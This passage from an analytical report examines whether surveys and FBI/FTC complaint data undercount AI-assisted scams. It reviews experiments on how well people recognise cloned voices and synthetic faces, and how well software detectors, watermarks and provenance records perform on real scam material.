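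The National Consumers League (2025) published a report in September 2025 that cites several steep increases, but they come from earlier data on other things, not from complaints up to that month. The largest, 644% between 2023 and 2024, is in messages about AI and deepfakes in criminal channels on Telegram. Others come from surveys of companies, in which the share that had experienced an audio deepfake scam rose from 37% in 2022 to 49% in 2024. The League also writes that fraud losses driven by generative AI reached $12.3 billion in 2023. That is close to the $12.5 billion the FBI recorded for *all* the cybercrime that people reported to IC3 that year.

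| Source | What it counts | Period | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, as described by AARP | Scam reports in which the victim identified AI | 2023 to an unstated date in 2025 | 20-fold rise |
| IC3 | Complaints that refer to AI | January to July 2025, and all of 2025 | Just over 9,000, then 22,364 |
| FTC document, as described by PYMNTS | Complaints about advertisements that mention AI | February 2023 and February 2024 | 2, then 14 |
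| Resemble AI | Deepfake incidents involving businesses | July to September 2025 | 980 |
| National Consumers League | Telegram messages about AI and deepfakes for fraud | 2023 to 2024 | 644% rise |

The sources with complaint data support the claim that people blamed AI for scams much more often in 2025 than in 2023, and probably more often late in 2025 than early in the year. But none of the sources discussed here shows a rise in deepfake complaints in particular through September 2025.

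### What can push the count up

Scammers' greater use of AI probably explains part of the increase. Lisa Reppell, who co-wrote the Microsoft study, told AARP that the increase coincides with the arrival of AI. AI tools became cheaper, better and easier to use over those two years, so scammers are unlikely to have ignored them.

But as AI spread, victims also learned more about it. Someone who heard an unnatural voice on the phone in early 2023 might have called it a recording or a robot. By 2025 the same person had probably heard of voice clones and deepfakes. In a 2025 University of Michigan poll cited by AARP, nearly nine in ten older adults said they worried about AI-enabled scams. People who are that worried are more likely to recognise AI in a scam, and also more likely to think a scam used AI when it didn't.

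Official warnings may have added to this during the months when IC3's count seems to have doubled. On 4 September 2025, the FBI and the American Bankers Association Foundation, which helped fund Gallup's survey, released an infographic to help Americans spot deepfake scams. On 5 December, the FBI warned about criminals who send altered photographs or videos as "proof of life" in fake kidnappings. People who learned from such warnings that the FBI was interested in AI had a new reason to mention it in a complaint.

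IC3's own procedures could also have produced some of the increase. The FBI notes that the details it adds to complaints can change as it investigates, so its statistics are a snapshot. Analysts may have reviewed complaints from early 2025 again and labeled more of them as involving AI. If AI complaints had come in at a steady rate all year, there would have been about 13,000 by the end of July. The first count would then have missed about 4,000 of them, which is a lot for an established category but possible for a new label.

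Something similar may explain a jump in the FBI's figures that can be accounted for without AI. Phishing and spoofing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, nearly 17-fold. The cause may be a wave of fraudulent messages, or a change in how people file complaints or how IC3 sorts them. Complaints in a category can therefore grow almost as fast as the AI reports in the Microsoft study without showing how much the crime itself has grown.

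An increase in reports of every kind will also raise the number that mention AI. The FTC added 32 member agencies and 70 data sources to its fraud database in 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), so its totals can rise even if fraud does not. In April 2025, GAO recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agree on a common definition of scams and harmonise how they collect data. The FBI and the FTC raised concerns, including their different legal mandates. As long as the agencies count differently, it is hard to check an increase at one against another's figures.

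Researchers could separate some of these causes with the reports they already have. Measuring AI reports as a share of all reports would remove the effect of a growing total. Searching the older reports for phrases such as "robot voice" or "computer voice", as well as for "AI" and "deepfake", would show how much of the increase comes from a change in vocabulary. Researchers could also compare the weeks before and after a well-publicised warning, such as an FBI infographic. A warning is unlikely to make scammers adopt AI within days, so a sudden jump in reports just after one would point to greater public awareness.

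None of this would reveal how many victims noticed nothing, and the case for a figure above 12% depends mainly on them.

### Why a rise does not settle the level

A twenty-fold increase could occur whether the AI share is too low, correct or too high. In the invented examples below, victims attribute two of every 1,000 scams to AI in 2023 and 40 of every 1,000 in 2025.

| What changed | Scams with AI per 1,000, 2023 and 2025 | What victims noticed or imagined | Counted AI share in 2025 | True AI share in 2025 |
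|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers used more AI | 2, then 40 | They noticed every case | 4% | 4% |
| Scammers used more AI | 10, then 200 | They noticed one case in five in both years | 4% | 20% |
| Victims became more alert | 200 in both years | They noticed 1% of cases, then 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Victims became more suspicious | 2 in both years | They noticed every case, and in 2025 wrongly blamed AI for 38 other scams | 4% | 0.2% |

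Complaint records alone don't show which of these situations occurred. Presumably AI use, victims' alertness and false alarms have all increased. If victims have become more alert, the rise is a sign that the undercount is shrinking. In the third example, the 2023 count was too low by a factor of 100, and the 2025 count by a factor of five.

Gallup's respondents answered in early 2026, so their answers already reflect any increase up to September 2025, whether in AI use or in people's readiness to suspect it. The increase would be a reason to think the 12% is too low if Gallup had measured the share in 2023 and others were still quoting it for 2025.

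The trend is more relevant to scams in 2026. If scammers' use of AI kept growing after the survey, 12% could be too low for 2026 even if it was right for 2025.

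## Experiments: how well people recognise synthetic voices, faces and text

Neither Gallup nor the FBI could check whether victims who blamed AI were right, or whether other victims had failed to notice it. Experimenters can check people's judgements because they know which voices and faces are fake. In recent experiments that scored real and fake voices separately, listeners recognised between 30% and 71% of the AI voices and mistook between 19% and 38% of the real voices for AI. Both kinds of error matter equally for the 12% figure.

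### How to read a score

In most of these experiments, participants judge clips or pictures one at a time as real or AI-generated. If half of the items are fake, someone who guesses will get about 50% right, which researchers call chance level. But people can score 50% in very different ways. In a test with 50 real clips and 50 fakes, two people would both get 50 right if one called everything real and the other called everything fake. The first would miss every fake, while the second would catch them all but mistake every real clip for a fake. Both have an extreme response bias, a tendency to favour one answer whatever they hear.

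An accuracy score therefore has to be split into two rates. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-positive rate is the share of real items that they call fake. If the two rates are equal, people can't tell the difference at all, however many fakes they "catch". Psychologists combine the rates into a single measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(false-positive rate).

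Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A *d*′ of 0 means that people can't distinguish fakes from real items. Someone who catches 84% of fakes and mistakes 16% of real speakers for fakes has a *d*′ of about 2.

### Voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning from $5 a month. They played real and cloned clips, averaging about five seconds, to 300 people who had first heard two labelled examples of each kind. The listeners identified 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

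Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and had to say whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. A parent who gets a call from a "son" in trouble makes this kind of judgement, but these listeners had never heard the speakers before. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of 40 studies, lists familiarity with the person among the factors that affect how well people spot a deepfake. A parent knows the real voice much better than a stranger does, but may never have heard it crying over the phone.

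Scammers who pose as a bank don't need to clone a particular person's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with generic AI voices, which ElevenLabs creates from settings for sex, age and accent. In October 2024, 150 UK-based listeners heard one sentence from each voice. The 50 who heard clones mixed with real voices called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. Their average *d*′ was 0.10, too close to zero to rule out chance. Another 50 heard generic voices instead of clones and did much better, calling 41% of the AI voices and 81% of the real ones human.

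The last 50 listeners heard all three kinds together. They called 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and 39% of the generic voices human. (Lavan and colleagues report a *d*′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in this test, but these percentages imply only about 0.9.)

Generic voices were therefore easier to catch than clones. Most impostors could use a generic voice, since they pose as businesses and officials far more often than as relatives. This makes the result for clones too pessimistic a guide to fake bank calls in general, although a scammer could also clone a stranger's voice for a bank call. The researchers also removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones. A real caller who breathes and coughs may be easier to recognise as human.

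The same 40 human recordings appeared in all three tests. Listeners took 19% of them for AI when the other voices were generic, but 38% when the other voices were clones. How readily people suspect that a real voice is AI evidently depends on what other voices they have been hearing. A victim who has just heard a perfect voice clone in a news report may therefore be more likely to mistake an ordinary human swindler for AI.

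*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports signs of a similar change over time. The study covers 35,532 answers from 1,768 people who played an online game in which each clip had an even chance of being real. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, which came from 138 speech systems. When 472 people played the same game in 2021, with fakes from 13 older systems, they recognised 72.9%. The share of real clips that players mistook for fakes changed more, from 27% in 2021 to 36% in the new study.

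Müller, who also works for the deepfake detection company Resemble AI, and Choong conclude that people have become more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. Their figures suggest that people have become worse at that too. People who call more clips fake should catch more fakes, yet the newer players caught slightly fewer than the 2021 players. The newer players' *d*′, a measure of how well they told fake clips from real ones, works out at about 0.9, down from 1.2. If they had been only as suspicious as the 2021 players, they would have caught about 62% of the fakes.

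The comparison is imperfect because the fakes and at least some of the real recordings changed between the two games, and the players were self-selected. Still, it is the best evidence here that people have become readier to mistake a human voice for AI, which would increase complaints about AI even if scammers had changed nothing.

Recognition rates also varied widely around the overall 71%, depending on the kind of speech system, and newer kinds were not always harder to catch. Players recognised 75% of the fakes from one older kind of system and 77% from one of the newer kinds, but only 61% from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. The 61% is almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues found. Earlier experiments generally gave higher scores. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts a large proportion of past results for voice clones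 between 60% and 80%, and Barrington and colleagues point out that several of the best-known studies did not use the best commercial tools of their day.

None of those clips sounded like a scam. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of four scam calls, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Two American men recorded them in calm and urgent tones, and the researchers made matching versions with generic voices from the service Play.ht, including the same "ums" and pauses. Twenty-two Americans judged the 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time. They could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so the score can't be fairly compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

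Listeners most often answered "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. The average *d*′ was about zero. With 22 listeners and four voices, the result could depend heavily on those particular voices. Participants took hesitations as a sign of a human, which is why the AI clips with scripted "ums" fooled them. Some labelled a call as AI because they assumed that banks use automated systems. A victim who reasons like that could blame AI for a call from a person in a call centre.

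Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to mark the passages that sounded artificial in 20 clips, which were fully synthetic, partly synthetic or real. The synthetic speech came from ElevenLabs and five open-source systems. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the real speech. These are shares of time, measured in slices of a fifth of a second, so the low figure is easy to misread. A listener who marked one odd second in a 12-second fake would score about 8%, but would still answer yes if Gallup asked whether the voice was AI. When the researchers pooled the marks, all five fully synthetic clips came out as partly synthetic, so the group had noticed something wrong with every one but underestimated how much.

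### Faces and video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools results from 56 papers and 86,155 participants, is the usual baseline for deepfakes in general. As Müller and Choong summarise it, people were right 55.5% of the time overall and 62% of the time with audio, their best medium. The overall figure doesn't show how many of the errors were fakes taken for real and how many were real items taken for fakes.

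In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2025) showed 1,276 people real and synthetic images, audio and video in a series of online surveys designed to resemble a social media feed. The fakes represented what people could make with publicly accessible tools at the time. Participants correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items and 38.8% of the items with synthetic content.

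Participants correctly identified 38.8% of the fakes, but they also called 35.4% of the authentic items fake. The difference is only 3.4 percentage points (*d*′ of about 0.1), so they could barely tell fake from real. They scored higher on authentic items (64.6%) than on fakes, but nearly all of that gap comes from response bias, because people leaned towards answering "real" whatever they saw or heard.

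Overall accuracy ranged only from 49% for images to 55% for video with sound. Faces were harder to judge than most other subjects, with accuracy of 47% for images of people compared with 55% for landscapes. Participants recognised 43% of videos that had a synthetic picture but authentic sound, compared with 49% of those in which both were synthetic. A scam video that alters real footage of a doctor and keeps some of the original speech may therefore be harder to detect than one that is entirely generated.

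| Experiment | What made the fakes | Fakes recognised | Real items taken for fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs, voice clones | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | ElevenLabs, voice clones | 42% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic and real voices | ElevenLabs, generic voices | 59% | 19% |
| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds | ElevenLabs, voice clones | 30% | 28% |
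| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds | ElevenLabs, generic voices | 61% | 28% |
| Müller and Choong | 138 speech systems | 71% | 36% |
| Cooke and colleagues | Publicly accessible tools for images, audio and video | 39% | 35% |

Older participants did worse in the surveys by Cooke and colleagues, especially when the material included sound. This could help explain why people aged 60 and over mention AI in their complaints to the FBI less often than minors do. But Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age on how well listeners told cloned voices from real ones, and Müller and Choong found no clear age trend among players aged 18 to 49.

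Skill at recognising synthetic faces doesn't seem to carry over to voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on both. Half of the 40 faces were real photographs, and half came from Adobe Firefly, a commercial image generator. Each face appeared for less than three seconds. Participants did better than chance with faces and with voices, but the researchers found no evidence that those who were good at one were also good at the other.

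That experiment used the same clones and human recordings as Lavan and colleagues, but this time listeners could tell them apart to some extent. Ivory and colleagues asked participants to wear headphones, played them four labelled examples of each kind and let them practise with feedback. They also had more than three times as many participants as any of the earlier tests, which makes a small ability easier to detect. Whichever difference explains the result, scam victims don't hear labelled examples before a call.

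The faces and videos in these experiments were all still pictures or recorded clips. They are fairly similar to a romance scammer's profile photograph, but not to a live video call, because on a call the victim can ask the other person to turn their head or pick something up.

### Text and live chat

The individual experiments described above used recordings or pictures, so their percentages cannot be applied to emails, text messages or chats. This gap matters because many of the scams in Gallup's survey involved text messages, emails or websites.

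The clues that listeners used suggest that synthetic text is harder to recognise than synthetic voices. Participants in Barrington and colleagues' study most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise when explaining how they judged whether a voice was real. Readers of an email have only the wording to judge, which a scammer can edit before sending. If readers treat a spelling mistake as a sign of a human writer, as listeners treated an "um", a scammer can add one.

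In a live chat or phone call, the victim can ask questions. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended ones to keep them talking, partly because of a follow-up test with 30 listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for clips in which the speaker read a script and 77% for unscripted clips. But the clones in the unscripted clips spoke a transcript of what a person had said spontaneously. The test therefore measured how convincingly a clone delivers natural speech, not whether people can recognise a chatbot by the answers it composes. Ron O'Brien noticed no mistakes in what he took to be a bot's voice.

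AI-written messages probably have a low recognition rate because there is little in them to notice. The percentages for voices don't help estimate how low the rate is.

### Confidence and training

Asking respondents how sure they were that AI was involved, and counting only the confident ones, would probably not have helped Gallup much with voices. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence was a guide to whether they were right about faces, but not about voices. Half of Bhatti and colleagues' participants were "very confident" in their judgement of an urgent AI call about tax, which most of them took for a human. Erscoi and Kinnunen also found overconfidence. Their listeners' average confidence was 71.5%, while the pooled verdict was correct for 12 of the 20 clips.

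General knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to help either. In the surveys by Cooke and colleagues, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those who said they had been unfamiliar with it scored 51.1%. Nine of the 22 people who judged the scam calls had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes. These nine got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group.

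Practice with immediate feedback works somewhat better. Müller and Choong's game revealed the right answer after every clip. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 were right 71% of the time and did not improve further after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing by round 50. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled the experiments that tried to improve detection and found an accuracy of 62.2%, considerably higher than in other experiments.

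Giving people examples helps less. In 2023, Mai and colleagues tested 529 people in English and Mandarin and found that examples of speech deepfakes helped only slightly, according to Scimex's *People struggle to identify speech deepfakes even after training*. Participants recognised 73% of the deepfakes, but those were made with weaker tools than today's. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

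Ivory and colleagues also cite research on synthetic faces in which some kinds of training made people more sceptical but no better at telling real from fake. If warnings about deepfakes lead more victims to blame AI, the AI share in a survey like Gallup's will rise, whether those victims have learned what to listen for or have only become more suspicious.

### From the laboratory to the victim

Participants in these experiments knew that some items were fake. Müller and Choong's players could replay a clip as often as they liked, and nobody was frightening them or asking for money. Barrington and colleagues expect people to pay less attention to a voice in real life and to be easier to fool. None of the listeners heard the clips over a telephone line. An ordinary phone call removes the highest frequencies, including some of the flaws that reveal a clone. It also makes human voices sound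 less natural, so listeners could mistake more real voices for fakes.

In other ways, victims have an advantage over participants in the experiments. Most clips lasted seconds, while a romance scam can run for months, giving the scammer hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Victims can also look up a photograph or ring the person who supposedly called.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), from November, calls the recent improvement in the naturalness of synthetic speech a "step change", so results from older tools probably overstate how well people recognise synthetic speech today. That matters less here because Gallup asked about scams in 2025, and Lavan and colleagues had made and tested their clones by October 2024. Scammers in 2025 had access to tools at least that good, though some will have used cheaper or older ones.

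The false-positive rates measured in the laboratory clearly don't apply to Gallup's survey. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues mistook 33% of real voices for AI. If victims of ordinary scams blamed AI that readily, about a third of Gallup's respondents would have said yes even if no scammer had used AI, but only 12% did. Unless people blame AI more often when it is absent than when it is present, the false-positive rate in the survey can't have been much above 12%.

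Participants who know that many of the clips are fake have good reason to answer "AI" on a slight suspicion. Victims thinking back over a scam lack that reason and seem to need more evidence before they say AI was used. This caution prevents false alarms but also makes people miss real cases, so neither the false-alarm rate nor the sensitivity measured in the laboratory carries over to victims.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that *d*′ comes from, can be used to roughly estimate how much they would miss. The table is based on the assumption that people keep the same ability to tell AI voices from real ones (the same *d*′) and only become more cautious about saying "AI".

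| Real voices taken for AI | AI voices recognised, with the ability of Barrington and colleagues' listeners | AI voices recognised, with the ability of Lavan and colleagues' clone group |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 61% | 36% |
| 12% | 33% | 14% |
| 5% | 18% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% |

If victims are no better than these listeners at telling voices apart, they would notice at most about a third of AI voices, and possibly far fewer. The widely quoted figure of 60% is therefore too high for a survey in which so few people said yes.

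This supports the view that victims often fail to recognise AI, but it doesn't establish that Gallup's 12% is too low. In the row with a false-positive rate of 12%, false alarms alone could account for every yes in the survey. Whether the figure is too low depends on how often victims wrongly blame AI, and an experiment in which half the clips are fake can't measure that for people who have lost money to real scams.

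The table could also be too pessimistic because, by the time Gallup asked, victims knew they had been deceived and had had weeks or months to think about it. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners left most synthetic speech unmarked but rated it lower for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity, so they seem to have sensed a difference that they didn't act on. A victim who felt a similar unease during a call may recall it after learning that the caller was a fraud, and conclude that the voice was AI.

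Someone who knows that a call was a scam may also, in hindsight, remember an ordinary pause as robotic. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which college students' judgements of audio varied when the material had political connotations. What people believe about a recording can therefore affect whether they think it is fake, and knowing that a call was a scam is a much stronger suggestion than a political theme.

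None of the experiments described here tested such second thoughts. Müller and Choong's players, unlike victims, learned the right answer after each clip, and then moved on to the next. Erscoi and Kinnunen call for studies of people who don't know that they may hear synthetic speech. Such a study could also test hindsight. Participants would take a call from either a person or an AI voice, with no mention of AI. Some weeks later, researchers would tell them that the caller had been an impostor and ask Gallup's question. The answers would give both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate under conditions much closer to those of the survey.

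## Investigations: why AI use often cannot be established afterwards

Unlike surveys and complaint files, an investigation could in principle establish independently whether a scammer used AI, but investigators seldom have enough material. They usually have the victim's account, the payment records and perhaps some messages, but rarely a recording of the call.

### What remains after a scam

The FBI's advice to victims suggests what a case file contains. In a July 2026 notice, the FBI asks victims for details of the person who contacted them, the websites, telephone numbers and profile names that person used, the dates and amounts of payments, the accounts involved, and a description of what happened. It doesn't ask for recordings of calls. *SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a detector for live calls, points out that a scam call is streamed audio, not a stored file, and that the money is gone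 before anyone could analyse a recording.

Payment records show where the money went, and they look the same whether the caller cloned a voice or used their own. Phone records may add the length of the call and a number, but scammers can fake the number. Emails and texts survive, but an investigator reading a single polished message can hardly tell better than the victim whether AI wrote it. The victim can describe the voice, but that is the same kind of judgement Gallup collected, and a helpline worker who writes down "AI voice" records that judgement without checking it.

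Some scams leave a file that someone can examine later, such as a voicemail, a video advertisement or a romance scammer's profile picture. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reports that recordings of voice-clone calls exist too, but that telecoms companies and police hold them. That makes it hard for researchers to test detectors on real scam calls. Of the 438 papers on deepfake detection that Raza classified, 276 dealt with video of public figures and none dealt mainly with spotting a fake during a live call.

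Investigators may not need to know whether a scammer used AI. As Ferraro told the Senate Special Committee on Aging, "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI". Since April 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited impersonating a business or government agency, and a caller who poses as a bank breaks it whether the voice is cloned or natural. A prosecutor has to show that somebody lied to get money, and a bank trying to stop a transfer needs the account number. Working out how the caller produced the voice takes time and helps with neither task. A closed case file that doesn't mention AI is therefore poor evidence that the scammer used none.

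### How well software detectors work

An investigator who does have a recording or video can run it through a detector, a program trained on real and fake examples that gives each new file a "fake" score. Researchers often measure detectors by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

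Detectors that look almost perfect in the laboratory do much worse on material that people come across online. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on social media or through the checking service TrueMedia.org. Between the developers' test data and this collection, the AUC of the best open-source detectors fell from 0.96 to 0.63 for video, from 1.00 to 0.58 for audio and from 0.94 to 0.56 for images. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes.

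The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio score is probably too high, because commercial detectors partly determined which answers counted as correct. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

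The labelling also shows why a scam call is harder to investigate than a viral video. Chandra and colleagues looked for the original material by running reverse image searches, looking up quotations and reading fact-checkers' articles. A doctored speech by a politician often has a genuine original to find, but a private call from "the bank" does not. The team still could not decide about some items and left them out. When the team's leader rechecked 342 audio labels, the second verdict differed from the first in 7.9% of cases. Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether it was possible to tell if the audio was real or fake, and only 0.6% of the labels changed from one to the other.

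Later tests on images and video had similar results. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and suspected deepfakes on social media. The best academic or government tools reached an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. Paid tools generally did better than free ones.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used 2,420 fake clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent video generators. Nine detectors that had scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on an earlier set of deepfakes scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on these clips. Four of the seven generators came out in 2026, so the result applies more to current scams than to the 2025 scams in Gallup's survey.

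The company BitMind reported better results for its own detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) gives an AUC of 0.915 for the images collected by Chandra and colleagues and 0.822 for the videos. But when the detector was set to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fake ones. An investigator who used that setting to avoid false accusations would miss most of the fakes.

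| Evaluation | Medium | Detectors | AUC on earlier test sets | AUC on circulated or newer material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Video | Best open-source | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Audio | Best open-source | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Images | Best open-source | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Video, audio, images | Best commercial | not given | 0.79, 0.93, 0.90 |
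| Lin and colleagues | Images, video | Best academic or government | not given | 0.75, 0.74 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video | Nine detectors | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 0.70 |
| Miyachi and Uys | Images, video | BitMind's own | not given | 0.92, 0.82 |

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight audio detectors on speech from ten recent systems. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate when the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector had a rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more.

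*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting a commercial detector, cites similar results. In a benchmark run by Podonos, nine of 11 downloadable detectors correctly classified only 48% to 63% of the clips, and one labelled every clip fake.

A much more encouraging result comes from the online game that Müller and Choong analysed, in which a detector was right 94.5% of the time across fakes from 138 speech systems, and more than 84% of the time for every type of system. Software can therefore detect recent synthetic speech under some conditions, but it is unclear whether it could do so with a recording of a scam call.

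### Compression, short clips and unfamiliar generators

Phone calls alter many of the small flaws that detectors look for. A scammer may play a clone through a loudspeaker or feed it straight into the call, and *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) describes how each stage of the process can distort the sound further. Raza warns that the phone system also distorts these flaws when it compresses the speech, cuts its frequency range and fills gaps left by missing data.

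Sharma and Wang's best detector had an equal error rate of 26.7% on unprocessed fakes. Compressing the fakes as MP3 files raised the rate to 48.4%, almost the level of guessing. Reducing them to roughly the sound quality of an ordinary phone line raised it only to 29.5%. Adding white noise lowered it, to 17.4% at the loudest level. That may be an artifact of the test, because the benchmark includes processed versions only of the synthetic clips, so the detector could have identified them by the noise.

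Compression can also make real speech look fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested several neural codecs, which use AI to compress sound, and found more detection errors at lower bitrates, where compression is stronger. At low bitrates, two of the codecs mainly caused detectors to misjudge genuine speech, while another mainly caused them to misjudge fakes. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that neural codecs impair detection more than conventional compression such as MP3. As *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* points out, genuine internet calls may use neural codecs too, so traces of one in a recording don't prove that a machine produced the voice.

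Social media platforms also shrink and compress pictures and videos. BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.94 on original images from one benchmark, 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after they were shrunk. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated the spread of videos through social media. AI models adapted to detect generated video caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before the simulated spread and 1.4% afterwards.

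Detectors often have only a few seconds of material to analyze. Some open-source audio models accept no more than four seconds, so Chandra and colleagues cut their recordings into four-second pieces. A piece may be mostly silence or music, and both reduced accuracy, even for detectors the team had retrained on part of the collection. Background music lowered accuracy by about 18% and made detectors miss many more fakes. Sharma and Wang also capped their clips at four seconds, and Shykula and colleagues used five-second videos without sound. Neither team tested longer versions for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length alone. A half-hour scam call would give an investigator far more to test, but only if someone had recorded it.

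Unfamiliar generators are probably the hardest problem, because a detector learns the flaws of the systems in its training data and a new system may not share them. None of Sharma and Wang's eight detectors had an equal error rate below 41% on Seed-VC, a program that converts one person's speech into another's voice. Updating detectors helps. BitMind's newer versions raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.94 on videos from generators that the company had not used to train its oldest version. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) shows that older methods can improve too. It describes a simple open-source detector whose accuracy on images from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* rose from 63% to 81%, almost matching the best commercial tool.

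A detector built in 2026 can be trained on audio from the voice generators of 2025, so a recording that nobody could classify at the time might be worth testing again if the police have kept it.

Even a large archive of recorded calls wouldn't give a reliable AI share unless researchers corrected for detection errors. Suppose 120 of 1,000 recorded scam calls used AI voices, and a detector missed 29% of these and wrongly flagged 29% of the others. It would flag about 85 AI calls and 255 human ones, so the apparent AI share would be 34% instead of 12%. If the detector caught only 24% of the AI calls and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the apparent share would be about 4%. To correct for such errors, researchers would need to know the detector's error rates on scam calls, and measuring those would require recordings of voices already known to be AI or human.

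### Watermarks and provenance records

Some AI tools mark what they produce with a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the sound or picture, or with a provenance record, which is data attached to a file that describes its origin. Ferraro describes one kind of provenance record, content credentials, which label media as captured by a human or generated by AI and make it hard to alter a file without leaving evidence. If an investigator finds an intact record that an AI tool made a video, that largely settles whether AI was used.

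The absence of a watermark or provenance record does not rule out AI use, because many files never had one and others lose it. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) describes generating speech with six open systems after switching off the built-in watermarks, which a scammer could also do. The researchers also added watermarks to finished recordings, so a watermark can point to a system that did not produce the speech. Provenance records are attached to files and can be lost when the content is passed on in another form. A phone call transmits only sound, and a screenshot of a marked picture is a new file without the original's record.

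A record can also be accurate without exposing the scam. If a romance scammer steals a real photograph, its record may correctly show that a camera took it, but not who is writing the messages. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that when social media platforms label AI content, users may wrongly assume that everything without a label is trustworthy.

### What officials and witnesses have said

Officials often say that AI is hard to recognise, but they usually mean for people who encounter a fake, not for investigators who examine it later. In a notice that Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership* dates to 20 July 2026, the FBI wrote that AI-generated content "is often difficult to identify". The statement appears in a list of tips for the public, which also advises people to look for distorted hands and inaccurate shadows and to ask the FBI for help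 when in doubt. The notice doesn't estimate how often people miss AI or explain how the bureau's own analysts identify it.

Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026) reports that Michael Machtinger of the FBI's Cyber Division told the Wall Street Journal that AI-created messages can look legitimate "to even the most trained individuals". His statement is about whether a message looks genuine. A careful human forger can also produce a convincing letter from a bank, so a message that fools experts need not involve AI.

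Winters (2026) made a stronger claim in *The AI Deception Machine*, written for the Consumer Federation of America as testimony for the Senate hearing on 29 July 2026. He said that even the world's leading deepfake experts can no longer distinguish AI-generated material from reality. He cites a profile of one expert, Hany Farid, who co-authored the voice-clone experiment by Barrington and colleagues. Its headline is about Farid no longer trusting his own eyes, which does not establish what he could find with software and time. Ferraro was more hopeful at the same hearing and recommended wider use of detection tools and provenance records.

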